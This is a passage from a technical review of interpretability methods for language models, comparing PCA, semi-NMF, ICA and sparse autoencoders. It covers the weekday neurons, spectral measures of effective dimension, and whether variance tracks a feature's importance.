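Keeping 1 per cent gave the best steering in all five layers tested. For detection, keeping 10 per cent scored higher than 1 per cent in four of six layers, although Shafran and colleagues call 1 per cent the best setting there too. All these differences are small compared with the variation between patterns.

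Starting from K-means clusters or singular vectors gave average scores similar to those from random starting values, and took fewer iterations. This suggests that the quality of the patterns does not depend much on the starting values. However, different starts could still produce different groups with equally good scores, and the averages would not show this.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, described the patterns and judged the continuations, so its tendencies could have influenced all three stages. To check the judging, Shafran and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8.

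The benchmarks also used fewer than 500 patterns, while public SAEs have many thousands of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise describes semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs on small evaluations but reports few systematic comparisons at large scale.

#### Merging specific groups into general ones

Shafran and colleagues also applied semi-NMF to its own output. They decomposed the table of loadings for 400 patterns into 200 patterns, then repeated the step to get 100 and 50. Afterwards they adjusted all the levels together to fit the original activations. On 200 sentences about units of time, GPT-2 Small's patterns for single days merged into broader ones such as "weekend", and then into "day of the week".

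They ran a broader test on 873 sentences about objects and their parts, with 500 specific patterns and 200 general ones. They amplified the patterns one at a time and recorded which next words became more likely. If a general pattern combines specific ones, it should promote many of the same words. In Llama, the general pattern's top 50 words included 46 per cent of the words that its specific patterns promoted most, compared with 5 per cent for randomly chosen patterns. In Gemma, the figures were 37 per cent and zero.

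The random baseline is too weak to support Shafran and colleagues' view that this is strong evidence that the hierarchy comes from the model rather than the method. The algorithm fits each general pattern to the loadings of its specific ones, so the general and specific patterns share neurons and should promote some of the same words even if the model had no hierarchy. A better baseline would combine unrelated patterns in the same way and measure how much the combination overlaps with the patterns it was made from.

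#### The weekday neurons

The clearest result, from Shafran and colleagues, is that the seven patterns for Monday to Sunday have many of their neurons with the largest loadings in common. Randomly chosen patterns shared few of these neurons. Saturday and Sunday also overlapped more with each other than with the working days.

They then separated the core neurons, which are in all seven lists, from the exclusive neurons, which are in only one. In GPT-2 Large, they amplified each set after the prompt "I think that" and measured the change in the logits of the seven days. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities.

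| Day | Its exclusive neurons: effect on that day | Its exclusive neurons: effect on the other six days | Core neurons: effect on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 | +5.8 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 | +5.7 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 | +5.4 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 | +5.8 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 | +6.0 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 | +5.4 |
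| Sunday | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 | +4.7 |

The core neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. A rise of 5.8 makes a word about 330 times more likely relative to one whose logit stays the same. Each set of exclusive neurons raised its own day's logit most and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions involved neighbouring days, with Thursday's neurons slightly raising Wednesday's logit and Saturday's raising Sunday's.

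This is better evidence for a feature group than a list of loadings, because changing the neurons changed the output as expected from their labels. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since seven different sets of neurons each favoured the correct day. The evidence for the core neurons is less specific, because the published figures cover only the seven days and do not show whether these neurons also promote months, other words for time or capitalised names. Amplifying neurons shows that they can affect the output, but not that the model depends on them when it writes about weekdays. Ablating them in sentences about weekdays would test that.

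The weekday neurons are a real example of the nested groups that make NMF ambiguous. The core neurons fire for every day, and Monday's exclusive neurons fire only when the core does. The Monday pattern can therefore include the core neurons or leave them out, provided that another pattern covers them. Semi-NMF included them here, and Shafran and colleagues found the division between core and exclusive neurons only by comparing the seven patterns.

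## What the leading components leave out

The neurons that distinguish Monday from Tuesday affect the model's output, but they probably account for very little of a layer's variance, so the first few principal components would miss them. The spectrum shows how much variance a given number of components leaves out, but not how many features, because a feature may have little variance or share its directions with other features.

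### Effective dimensions

Two common measures turn a spectrum into a number of effective dimensions. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along component i, they are

- Participation ratio: (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which equals 1/Σpᵢ²
- Entropy-based effective rank: exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal n when n components share the variance equally, and 1 when one component has all of it. The participation ratio squares each component's share of the variance, so it depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues. The effective rank gives more weight to a long tail of small ones. *NerVE* (2026) uses both measures to compare the eigenvalue spectrum of a feed-forward layer before and after its nonlinear function.

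| Spectrum | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Six neurons (4.1, 2.9 and four of 0.5) | 3.09 | 3.92 |
| The same without private variance (3.6 and 2.4) | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| Six neurons plus the noisy seventh (10, 4.1, 2.9 and four of 0.5) | 2.86 | 3.81 |

The six neurons have two causes, but their private variance raises both measures well above 2. Adding an unrelated seventh neuron with a large variance lowers both measures, even though the data have one more independent source of variation. A dominant component also lowers both. If PC1 has 97 per cent of the variance, as it does in some residual streams, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/0.97², or 1.06, however many features the other directions represent.

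### Measured spectra of feed-forward layers

Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, applied these measures to feed-forward neurons in small Llama-style models with nominally 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. They trained each size with eight feed-forward widths, from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. These are some of their results for the 250-million models, with the median layer's values. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

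| Neurons per layer | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 20 | 221 | 26.7 |
| 2,048 | 26 | 514 | 24.5 |
| 3,072 | 29 | 717 | 23.3 |
| 4,608 | 23 | 764 | 22.5 |

The participation ratio hardly changed between the narrowest and widest layers in the table, while the effective rank more than tripled and the predictions kept improving. The dominant components alone would have shown little difference between these models. The wider models also had more parameters, so the extra low-variance directions may not have caused the improvement.

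Across all eight widths, doubling the width multiplied the effective rank by about 1.8 to 2.1, depending on model size (a power law with an exponent of 0.87 to 1.07). It multiplied the participation ratio by about 1.3 to 1.5 (an exponent of 0.41 to 0.60). Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a layer mostly adds directions with little variance.

The participation ratios are too erratic to support a precise law. At 1,536 neurons, for example, the largest model had a participation ratio of 65, more than twice its value at 3,072. The confidence interval for the exponent includes 1 (growth in proportion to width) for all three model sizes, and also includes 0 (no growth) for two of them.

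Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, compared existing models and found that the larger ones had a lower effective rank as a share of layer width. In Jha and Reagen's experiments, that share stayed roughly constant as width grew. The two results are compatible because larger models also differ in depth and training.

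#### How many directions hold 80 per cent of the variance

Jha and Reagen also describe the spectrum as a power law, in which the eigenvalue of component k is proportional to k^(−α). They give an exponent α of about 1.1 to 1.3 as typical of Llama-style models. In a layer of 2,048 neurons that followed such a law exactly, the number of components needed for 80 per cent of the variance would be:

| Exponent | Components needed | Share of all directions |
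|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 397 | 19% |
| 1.1 | 213 | 10% |
| 1.2 | 100 | 5% |
| 1.3 | 46 | 2% |

These values are calculated from the formula, not measured. Jha and Reagen also use synthetic spectra in their illustration. They summarise it as showing that exponents below about 1.2 require at least half of the directions, but this does not match the numbers they give, in which a quarter of the directions holds 83 per cent of the variance at an exponent of 1.0.

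The real share is probably higher than the formula suggests. A pure power law with an exponent of 1.1 over 2,048 directions has a participation ratio of about 24 and an effective rank of about 160. The 250-million-parameter model with that width had a participation ratio of 26 and an effective rank of 514. The leading components match the formula well, but the tail contains much more variance than it predicts.

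#### Information in the tail

The tail contains more than noise. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) measured how steeply eigenvalues of the residual stream fall beyond the leading components, for example between components 100 and 200 in 12-layer models. They trained each type of model with several batch sizes (amounts of text per update). Models with flatter tails early in training needed less text to reach a target prediction accuracy. Within each type of model, the rank correlation averaged 0.97.

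Models trained to the same accuracy with different batch sizes had different spectra, whereas changing only the random seed made much less difference. A spectrum therefore depends partly on how a model was trained, and two models that predict text equally well may need different numbers of components.

### Why PCA misses features in superposition

Keeping every component would still not be enough to find features in superposition. The simplest exact case has three features in a plane, with directions at 120 degrees to one another:

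d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose each feature is present on 10 per cent of tokens, independently of the others and always with a strength of 1. Its strength then has a variance v of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The covariance matrix of the two coordinates is

C = v(d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + d₃d₃ᵀ) = 1.5v I = 0.135 I

The variance is 0.135 in every direction, so PCA cannot rank one axis above another. The features are still easy to see on a scatter plot, where about 73 per cent of tokens lie at the centre and 24 per cent lie at the ends of three arms, one for each feature.

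Factor analysis does no better. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so it treats all their variance as specific to each coordinate and finds no common factor. The participation ratio is exactly 2, one fewer than the number of features.

Changing how often the features occur helps only partly. If the first feature is present on 20 per cent of tokens instead of 10, the variance along its direction rises to 0.205 and PC1 points along it. But PC2 is then a contrast between the other two features, the second minus the third.

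The same problem exists in higher dimensions. PCA returns at most one component per neuron, so it cannot give every feature in superposition a component of its own. If the feature directions are spread evenly enough, the covariance matrix is again proportional to the identity.

#### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, not merely uncorrelated. Sums of independent variables tend to be closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for scores that are as far from normal as possible. Varimax applies the same idea by looking for high kurtosis.

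The three features show that the choice of statistic matters:

| Scores measured | Variance | Kurtosis | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along a feature | 0.135 | 5.56 | 1.09 |
| Opposite to a feature | 0.135 | 5.56 | −1.09 |
| At right angles to a feature | 0.135 | 5.56 | 0 |

Kurtosis, like variance, is the same in every direction, so a method that uses only kurtosis could not find these features. Skewness, which measures whether a distribution has a longer tail on one side, is greatest in exactly the three feature directions. It identifies the features here because they are either absent or positive.

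The standard form of ICA also returns no more components than there are dimensions, so it would give two directions in this plane, whichever statistic it used.

#### Sparse coding

Sparse coding, the idea behind SAEs, removes that limit, because its list of directions may be longer than the number of dimensions. The basic SAE learns its list by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction, fⱼ is the amount of direction j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large amounts, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, explain.

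With the three true directions in its list, sparse coding can use a single amount of 1 to describe any token that has one feature. With two perpendicular axes instead, the amounts add up to at least 1.24 on average, even if each axis can be used in both directions. Both lists reconstruct the data perfectly, but the penalty favours the three true features because their amounts have a smaller total.

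Superposition still loses some information. The three directions add up to zero, so a token with all three features looks the same as a token with none. With the frequencies used here, this happens on one token in a thousand.

The sparsity penalty can also lead an SAE to learn the wrong features. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, which affects pairs of features where one implies the other, such as "pig" and "mammal". Using both features for a pig incurs a larger penalty than using one "pig" feature that already includes the mammal direction, so the SAE may learn "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. Nested groups made NMF ambiguous in a similar way, but here the penalty favours one of the solutions.

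### Concept directions and the unembedding matrix

If concepts mostly occupied low-variance directions in real models, the leading components would miss them even without superposition. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports a result of this kind, but it measures variance across the rows of the unembedding matrix, not across activations. This matrix converts the last residual-stream vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and it has one row, γ, per token. Acharya and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of the average of γγᵀ over these rows.

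One study examined 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each of 27 concepts, such as a change of verb form or a translation between languages, it averaged the difference in final-layer activations between paired words to get a concept direction. It then measured how much of each concept direction lay along each eigenvector.

Taken in order of decreasing variance, the eigenvectors had to cover an average of 92.6 per cent of the unembedding variance to contain half of a concept direction's squared length. For random directions, the figure was 75.8 per cent. Acharya and colleagues also compared the whole cumulative curve with the curve for a direction whose squared length is spread in proportion to the variance. This comparison gives a negative score when a direction favours the low-variance eigenvectors. All 17 models had negative scores, with an average of −0.28.

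Random directions are also negative on this measure, because a few eigenvectors have much of the variance and a random direction doesn't favour them. Subtracting the value for random directions gives a fairer comparison and shrinks the average to −0.08, so a random direction would show about 70 per cent of the headline effect. Concept directions lie further into the tail than random ones in 13 of the 17 models, the exceptions being two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

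Several other controls support the smaller effect:

- Taking differences between paired words could cancel high-variance parts that the words share. SAE features and linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the activations, do not use such differences, and both gave negative values too. Acharya and colleagues tested each on only two or three models.
- Eight ways of building the matrix, with and without centring or weighting by word frequency, all gave similar or stronger results.
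- Adding 15 more categories of meaning, such as animals and their young, left the average unchanged.
- Differences between the unembedding rows themselves behaved in the opposite way. In all four models tested against random pairs of tokens, rows for paired concept words differed mainly along high-variance directions.

Acharya and colleagues suggest that PCA may therefore miss concepts. This does not follow directly, because they measured variance across the rows of the unembedding matrix, whereas PCA of activations orders directions by variance across tokens. A direction with little variance in the unembedding matrix has little direct effect on the logits, but the residual stream may still vary greatly along it. The concepts were also word-level contrasts, and the study did not examine feed-forward neurons.

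They also steered five models with two parts of each concept direction, the part in the top tenth of the eigenvectors and the part in the bottom tenth. The top part damaged predictions more in four of the five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised perplexity by 383 per cent, compared with 223 per cent for the bottom part. They counted only settings where neither part raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent, a limit they chose after running the experiment. Steering along directions that have more influence on the logits should cause more damage, so this result does not show where the concepts are.

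### Principal components compared with SAE features

PCA may still be good enough in practice, and researchers have often compared it with SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early comparison. It used a language model to describe each direction from examples of text that activated it, then scored each description by how well it predicted activations on other text. SAE features scored higher on average than principal components.

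This kind of test suits sparse features. A typical SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so one short description can cover the tokens where it is active. A principal component has a positive or negative score on nearly every token, and it may combine several features even if each one is easy to describe.

#### Concept detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts per layer in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 72 texts that expressed it and 72 that did not. Each method had to detect the concept in new texts and steer the model towards it. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection, and prompting was best for steering, followed by finetuning. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

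For this benchmark's PCA baseline, Wu and colleagues took only the activations from texts that expressed the concept, subtracted their mean, and used the first principal component as the concept's direction. Subtracting the mean removes whatever these activations have in common, so if the concept added the same vector to every token, none of it would remain and the first component would describe some other difference between the texts. The method can work only if the concept is stronger on some tokens than on others. Difference-in-means uses the mean that this baseline subtracts.

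A second baseline, linear artificial tomography, avoids part of this problem. It randomly pairs activations drawn from both kinds of text, scales each pair's difference to length 1 and computes PC1 of the differences. About half of the pairs contain one activation of each kind, so the concept can contribute to the variance. Neither baseline tests whether the leading components of ordinary text summarise co-activation well.

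The ranking of SAEs is also disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, using AxBench's ratings on two layers of Gemma-2-9B and topics from Stack Exchange forums.

SAEBench covers a wider range of tasks. Karvonen and colleagues used eight measures to evaluate more than 200 SAEs. One measure, sparse probing, selects the few features that best separate two kinds of text and tests how well a simple classifier can use them. Another removes the features for one concept and checks whether classifiers for other concepts still work. Baseline methods beat the SAEs on several tasks, and SAEs with better reconstructions did not reliably do better on the practical tests.

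Some of these measures are themselves unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits SAEBench. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the audit found noise in several of the measures and cases where they failed to track the recovery of known features.

In Shafran and colleagues' localisation tests, PCA did about as well as SAEs on facts about places and better on the multiple-choice task, although the SAEs were trained on less relevant text. PCA can therefore find useful subspaces even when its individual axes are hard to interpret.

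#### Reconstruction with 64 numbers per token

The clearest advantage of SAEs is in reconstruction. Delisle and Tan compared methods that describe each token's residual-stream vector with at most 64 numbers. They measured the error outside PC1 because, in many models, PC1 accounts for so much of the variance that it hides differences elsewhere. "Fixed PCA" always uses PC2 to PC65. "Adaptive PCA" uses the 64 components with the largest scores on each token. The SAE uses up to 64 directions per token, from a set with four times as many directions as the vector has coordinates.

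| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74.5% | 63.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 58.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3% | 42.6% | 20.7% |

Each percentage is the share of variance outside PC1 that a method left unexplained. For Llama, letting PCA choose different components for each token reduced the error by 11 points. Switching to the SAE reduced it by another 34 points, so most of the SAE's advantage came from its different and longer list of directions. The methods ranked in the same order in all nine models Delisle and Tan tested. They used activations from the SAEs' training data, but the SAEs did almost as well on new text, with an error of 25.5 per cent for Llama.

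Directions that reconstruct activations better are not necessarily the model's own features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct everything with one active feature per token and explain nothing. It would store a separate direction for every activation vector.

#### Which summary is more compact

In PCA's defence, it stores far less. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, fixed PCA needs 64 directions of 4,096 numbers each, or about 262,000 in total. The SAE has 16,384 such directions, or 67 million numbers, and its encoder needs about as many again. Even without its encoder, the SAE is about eight times as long as the full list of covariances it would replace as a summary of co-activation.

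The SAE is more compact only for a reader who wants to understand one token at a time. Each token requires looking up at most 64 features, each of which may have a short description. An overview of the whole layer would require reading all 16,384, and it would also depend on the training run. Delisle and Tan found that between 44 and 68 per cent of an SAE's features, depending on the model, had a close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. Principal components with well-separated eigenvalues do not depend on a random start.

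These comparisons also don't settle the choice for neurons, because they all concern the residual stream. In small tests on feed-forward neurons that used only a few hundred patterns, semi-NMF did about as well as SAEs, so a useful list doesn't have to contain thousands of directions.

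## When a component counts as a feature group and when as an artefact

A list of patterns is useful only if its entries stand for something in the model. When researchers call a component "meaningful", they may be making any of three claims:

- The component recurs when someone applies the same method to new text.
- The neurons with the largest loadings respond to a property that a person can name, such as weekdays.
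- Changing the component changes the model's output as the name predicts.

Each claim can be true without the others. A component that separates the first token of every text from all later tokens will recur in any corpus, but its neurons may have nothing to do with what the text is about. Neurons may respond to legal terms without affecting any prediction, because later layers do not use their output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a standard from neuroscience that combines the last two claims: a pattern of activity represents something if an observer can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and if changing the pattern changes behaviour as expected. A feature group should also recur, so it has to meet all three conditions.

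Even tests of the third claim are open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing a subspace can alter the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which makes the subspace wrongly appear to store the information. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, that this notion of an illusion also rules out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. The dispute concerns subspaces that a program selects for their effect on the output. PCA doesn't use the output, so its components should be less prone to the problem.

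### Artefacts of the method, the sample and the model

An artefact of the method comes from the calculation, as with noise components, arbitrary axes and the effects of uncentred data.

An artefact of the sample comes from which text is chosen and how it is cut into passages. A corpus that is half code produces components that a corpus of novels does not. With passages of 128 tokens, one in every 128 rows of the activation matrix is a first token, and with passages of 4,096 tokens, first tokens are 32 times rarer. The rank of a component that depends on first tokens will therefore change with passage length.

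Some components come from the model's internal processes, such as marking the start of a text or tracking position. These components recur in new text, and removing them can ruin the model's predictions, so they are artefacts only for someone looking for feature groups.

The boundary between feature groups and artefacts is not sharp, since a token's position is also a property of the input, and a model may use it to decide when to end a line. A component is more likely to be an artefact if it is present whatever the text is about and if removing it damages predictions of every kind.

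### The argument from variance

Researchers who interpret only the first few components rely, often without saying so, on an argument like this:

1. Neurons that serve the same feature covary.
2. Covariance between neurons comes mainly from shared features.
3. The features with the most variance matter most to the model.
4. The leading components are therefore groups of neurons that serve the model's most important features.

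The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. All three hold in the six-neuron example, yet PC1 combines both groups and PC2 subtracts one from the other. At best, the argument shows that the leading components together span the right subspace.

#### Neurons that divide a feature between them

The first premise holds for near-duplicate neurons that respond to the same word, but fails when each neuron responds in only some of the cases where a feature is present.

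Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give the example of "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute it with one neuron for "X without Y" and another for "Y without X":

| X | Y | Neuron A: X without Y | Neuron B: Y without X | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
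| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A computes "X and not Y" and neuron B computes "Y and not X", so their sum is XOR. If all four combinations of X and Y are equally common, A and B have a correlation of −0.33, although the network uses both to compute XOR. PC1 is A minus B, with a variance of 0.25. This equals X minus Y, so it shows which input is on when only one is. XOR is PC2, with a variance of 0.125. A network could instead compute XOR by subtracting a neuron for "X and Y" from a neuron for "X or Y". Those two neurons have a correlation of +0.33, but XOR is again PC2, with half the variance of PC1.

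Something similar may happen with the weekday neurons. Monday-only and Tuesday-only neurons both help to represent days of the week, but they should fire on different tokens.

#### Features that occur together in text

Neurons can also covary because unrelated features tend to occur in the same kind of text. Suppose half of a corpus is code and half is prose. Ten neurons have an activation of 1 inside brackets, ten others have an activation of 1 inside indented blocks, and each is otherwise at 0. Each feature is present on 50 per cent of code tokens and 5 per cent of prose tokens. The two features are independent within code and within prose.

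If w is the share of code, p and q are the frequencies of the two features, and the subscripts stand for code and prose, the covariance between a bracket neuron and an indentation neuron is

w(1 − w)(p_code − p_prose)(q_code − q_prose) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.051

That is a correlation of 0.25. PC1 then combines all twenty neurons, with an eigenvalue of 2.5, and explains 63 per cent of the variance. In code alone, the covariance is zero and the two groups each have an eigenvalue of 2.5, so the component that combines all twenty explains no more variance than any other mixture of the two groups.

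The label "code" describes well where PC1 from the mixed corpus is active, and a reader would probably choose it. The component would also recur in any corpus with a similar mixture. But none of the twenty neurons detects code, and amplifying them might only make the model write more brackets and indentation.

Lampinen and colleagues avoid this problem by building datasets whose features are statistically independent. They note that their measure of a feature's variance could otherwise count the same variance once for each of two correlated features. Nobody can make the features of natural text independent, so a covariance between neurons could have either explanation until someone compares the neurons within one kind of text.

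#### Variance and importance

Lampinen and colleagues directly tested whether variance tracks importance. They trained small four-layer feed-forward networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network was trained to report two features through separate outputs, and the remaining inputs were irrelevant. They examined the last layer before the outputs, where both features have the same role because only a linear step is needed to read each one off. The variance shares below come from the account in *Representation biases*.

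| | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The value of one input | Whether the sum of four other inputs is odd |
| Accuracy on new data | 100% | 100% |
| Share of the layer's variance | More than 50% | About 5% |
| Accuracy with only two principal components | 100% | Chance |

The first two components divide the inputs into two clusters by the easy feature and barely reflect the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the network kept at least four components. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature moved to even later components.

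A further test confirmed that the network uses both directions. Moving the activations along either feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other, unless the move was extremely large. The hard feature, which had a tenth of the variance, needed a smaller move because its two values lie closer together.

Part of the gap arises because networks learn the easy feature first, and training them on the hard one beforehand narrows it. The rest arises because a hard feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads its variance over several patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

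A feature present in 10 per cent of the training data also had less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50 per cent. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, features reported earlier tended to have more variance. In tests with English sentences, a noun's identity had far more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity has more possible values.

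These tendencies have exceptions. Image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. With the common training algorithm Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the harder feature had slightly more variance. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict for a new model, but any such bias makes variance an unreliable measure of importance.

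One objection is that the experiment makes the features equally important by design, whereas in ordinary training the high-variance features may matter more. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study by Fel and colleagues of an image classifier trained on photographs, in which simpler features tended to be more important to its decisions. In their follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues also consider whether "bias" is the right word, since the two features require different computations. They answer that, whatever the differences are called, an analyst who looks only at high-variance directions will miss some of the features a system uses.

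### Variance and importance in language models

The evidence from language models is mixed. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, added vectors of equal length to the final-layer activations of GPT-2 Small and measured, in nats, how much the predicted probabilities changed. Eight random directions changed them by an average of 0.56 nats, the top eight principal components by 0.12, and the eight directions to which the predictions are most sensitive by 6.0.

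Steps of equal length measure the model's sensitivity to each direction, but activations also vary more along a high-variance direction in ordinary use, which could offset low sensitivity. Quemy therefore also removed the variation along the two directions that account for 90 per cent of the variance, and the model's predictions on a sample passage did not get worse.

The result does not hold for every model. In the final layers of Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5-0.5B, two other small open models, Quemy found that choosing 32 directions by variance preserved predictions slightly better than choosing them by their effect on the logits. Choosing by variance also worked better in the middle of GPT-2 Small. Keeping 64 directions at layer 6 gave a perplexity of 130 when they were chosen by variance and 264 when they were chosen by their effect on the logits. The logit measure does not account for what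 the remaining layers do with the activations.

All six models needed 70 to 90 per cent of the residual stream's directions to keep perplexity within 5 per cent of its normal value. The leading components are therefore not enough to run the model, even where they are a good first choice. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports a more extreme case in GPT-2, where keeping only eight components in the middle layers raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441, although they held about 95 per cent of the variance.

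This shows that the model depends on the small components, but not that the large ones are unimportant. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it, and reports that sensitivity is about the same in all directions. Importance would then be about as concentrated as variance. Salfati's conclusion that importance is widely spread therefore does not follow from the formula and needs support from the projection results.

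*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compares the variance that SAE features explain with their relevance to one task, choosing which of two names should complete a sentence. The SAE explained 99.7 per cent of the variance at the position where the model gives its answer, but the fifteen features that responded selectively to names explained only 30.7 per cent. The most selective feature explained 3.4 per cent, while the feature with the largest activation explained about 25 per cent. Much of the remaining 69 per cent may be irrelevant to the task, although it could also contain information about names that the SAE does not isolate.

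### Transformers with known hidden variables

PCA has worked well where researchers know in advance what a model should represent. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained small transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The model receives only the tokens, so it can at best estimate the probability of each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so every possible estimate is a point in a triangle. The estimates that occur form an intricate pattern inside it.

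Piotrowski and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when they plotted the leading principal components of the final residual stream. Between the attention block and the feed-forward block, the components showed a different pattern, which matched their theory of what attention alone can compute. For some settings of the process, the theory requires two attention heads (units that each gather information from earlier tokens in their own way). In those settings, models with one head showed an incomplete pattern, and adding a second head completed it.

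PCA had found the right plane, but in some cases Piotrowski and colleagues rotated the components slightly within it to line them up with the axes from the theory.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, extended the approach to five hidden processes running at once. Each process emits part of a token, and the model sees only the combined token, which is one of 432 possibilities. Tracking one process takes two numbers, so tracking the five separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

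Before training, about 100 principal components were needed to explain 95 per cent of the residual stream's variance, but after training 11 were enough. A model that tracked every combination would need 135 by the same measure, so the result clearly favours separate tracking. The count alone is weaker evidence that the model estimates hidden states, because the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) already have about 12 dimensions, enough to record which parts make up each token. Shai and colleagues found better evidence by using linear regressions to recover the expected pattern for each of the five processes.

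Because the leading components did not show which dimensions belonged to which process, Shai and colleagues generated sequences in which only one process varied and ran PCA on each set. The top two components for each process became nearly perpendicular to those for the others during training. In another experiment, each process depended on the ones before it, so their states covaried, but the model still learned to represent them separately. PCA on ordinary sequences would tend to combine such processes, because it returns uncorrelated scores.

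These experiments are easier than analysing natural text for several reasons. The model has far more dimensions than it needs, so superposition is unnecessary. Every hidden variable helps to predict the next token, and none has a thousand times the variance of another. Most importantly, the researchers have a list of the hidden variables, which nobody has for ordinary text. They can rotate the components towards those variables, fit regressions to them, and generate data in which one variable changes while the rest stay fixed.

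Piotrowski and colleagues add that language is hierarchical and that most sequences of words never occur, whereas their process can produce any sequence. Shai and colleagues think it plausible that larger models also represent separate factors in separate subspaces, but say finding those subspaces without knowing the factors will require new tools.

### Simplified models outside their training data

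A low-rank summary may describe a model well on familiar text but fail on unfamiliar text. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. The training sentences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models have to track which bracket is still open, and they do so mainly with attention in the second layer.

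An attention head decides where to look by comparing two kinds of vector, called queries and keys. Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors from 1,000 training sentences, computed their singular vectors and projected all queries and keys onto the first few. They then ran the simplified model beside the original one:

| Test sentences | Original model | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements of brackets | Perfect accuracy | With four dimensions, nearly always the same answer as the original |
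| New arrangements of brackets | Almost perfect accuracy | Often a different answer |
| Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% accuracy | With eight dimensions, more errors, especially at depths 11 and 12 |

A researcher who tested only familiar sentences would have concluded that four dimensions explain the attention head. The leading dimensions encode coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and these are enough for most familiar cases. New arrangements require finer distinctions, which the omitted dimensions encode.

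The same happened with larger models that predicted the next character of Java code. After Friedman and colleagues simplified single attention heads, the models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was one head that helps copy words from earlier in the text. With 16 of its 64 dimensions kept, agreement on repeated words fell to 75 per cent in Java and as low as 61 per cent in the other languages.

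Deeper nesting in Java caused no extra disagreement. Friedman and colleagues suggest that bracket types in human-written code correlate with other features of the context, so the model can often close a bracket correctly without tracking it exactly. The co-occurrence of features in text can therefore also hide what a summary has lost.

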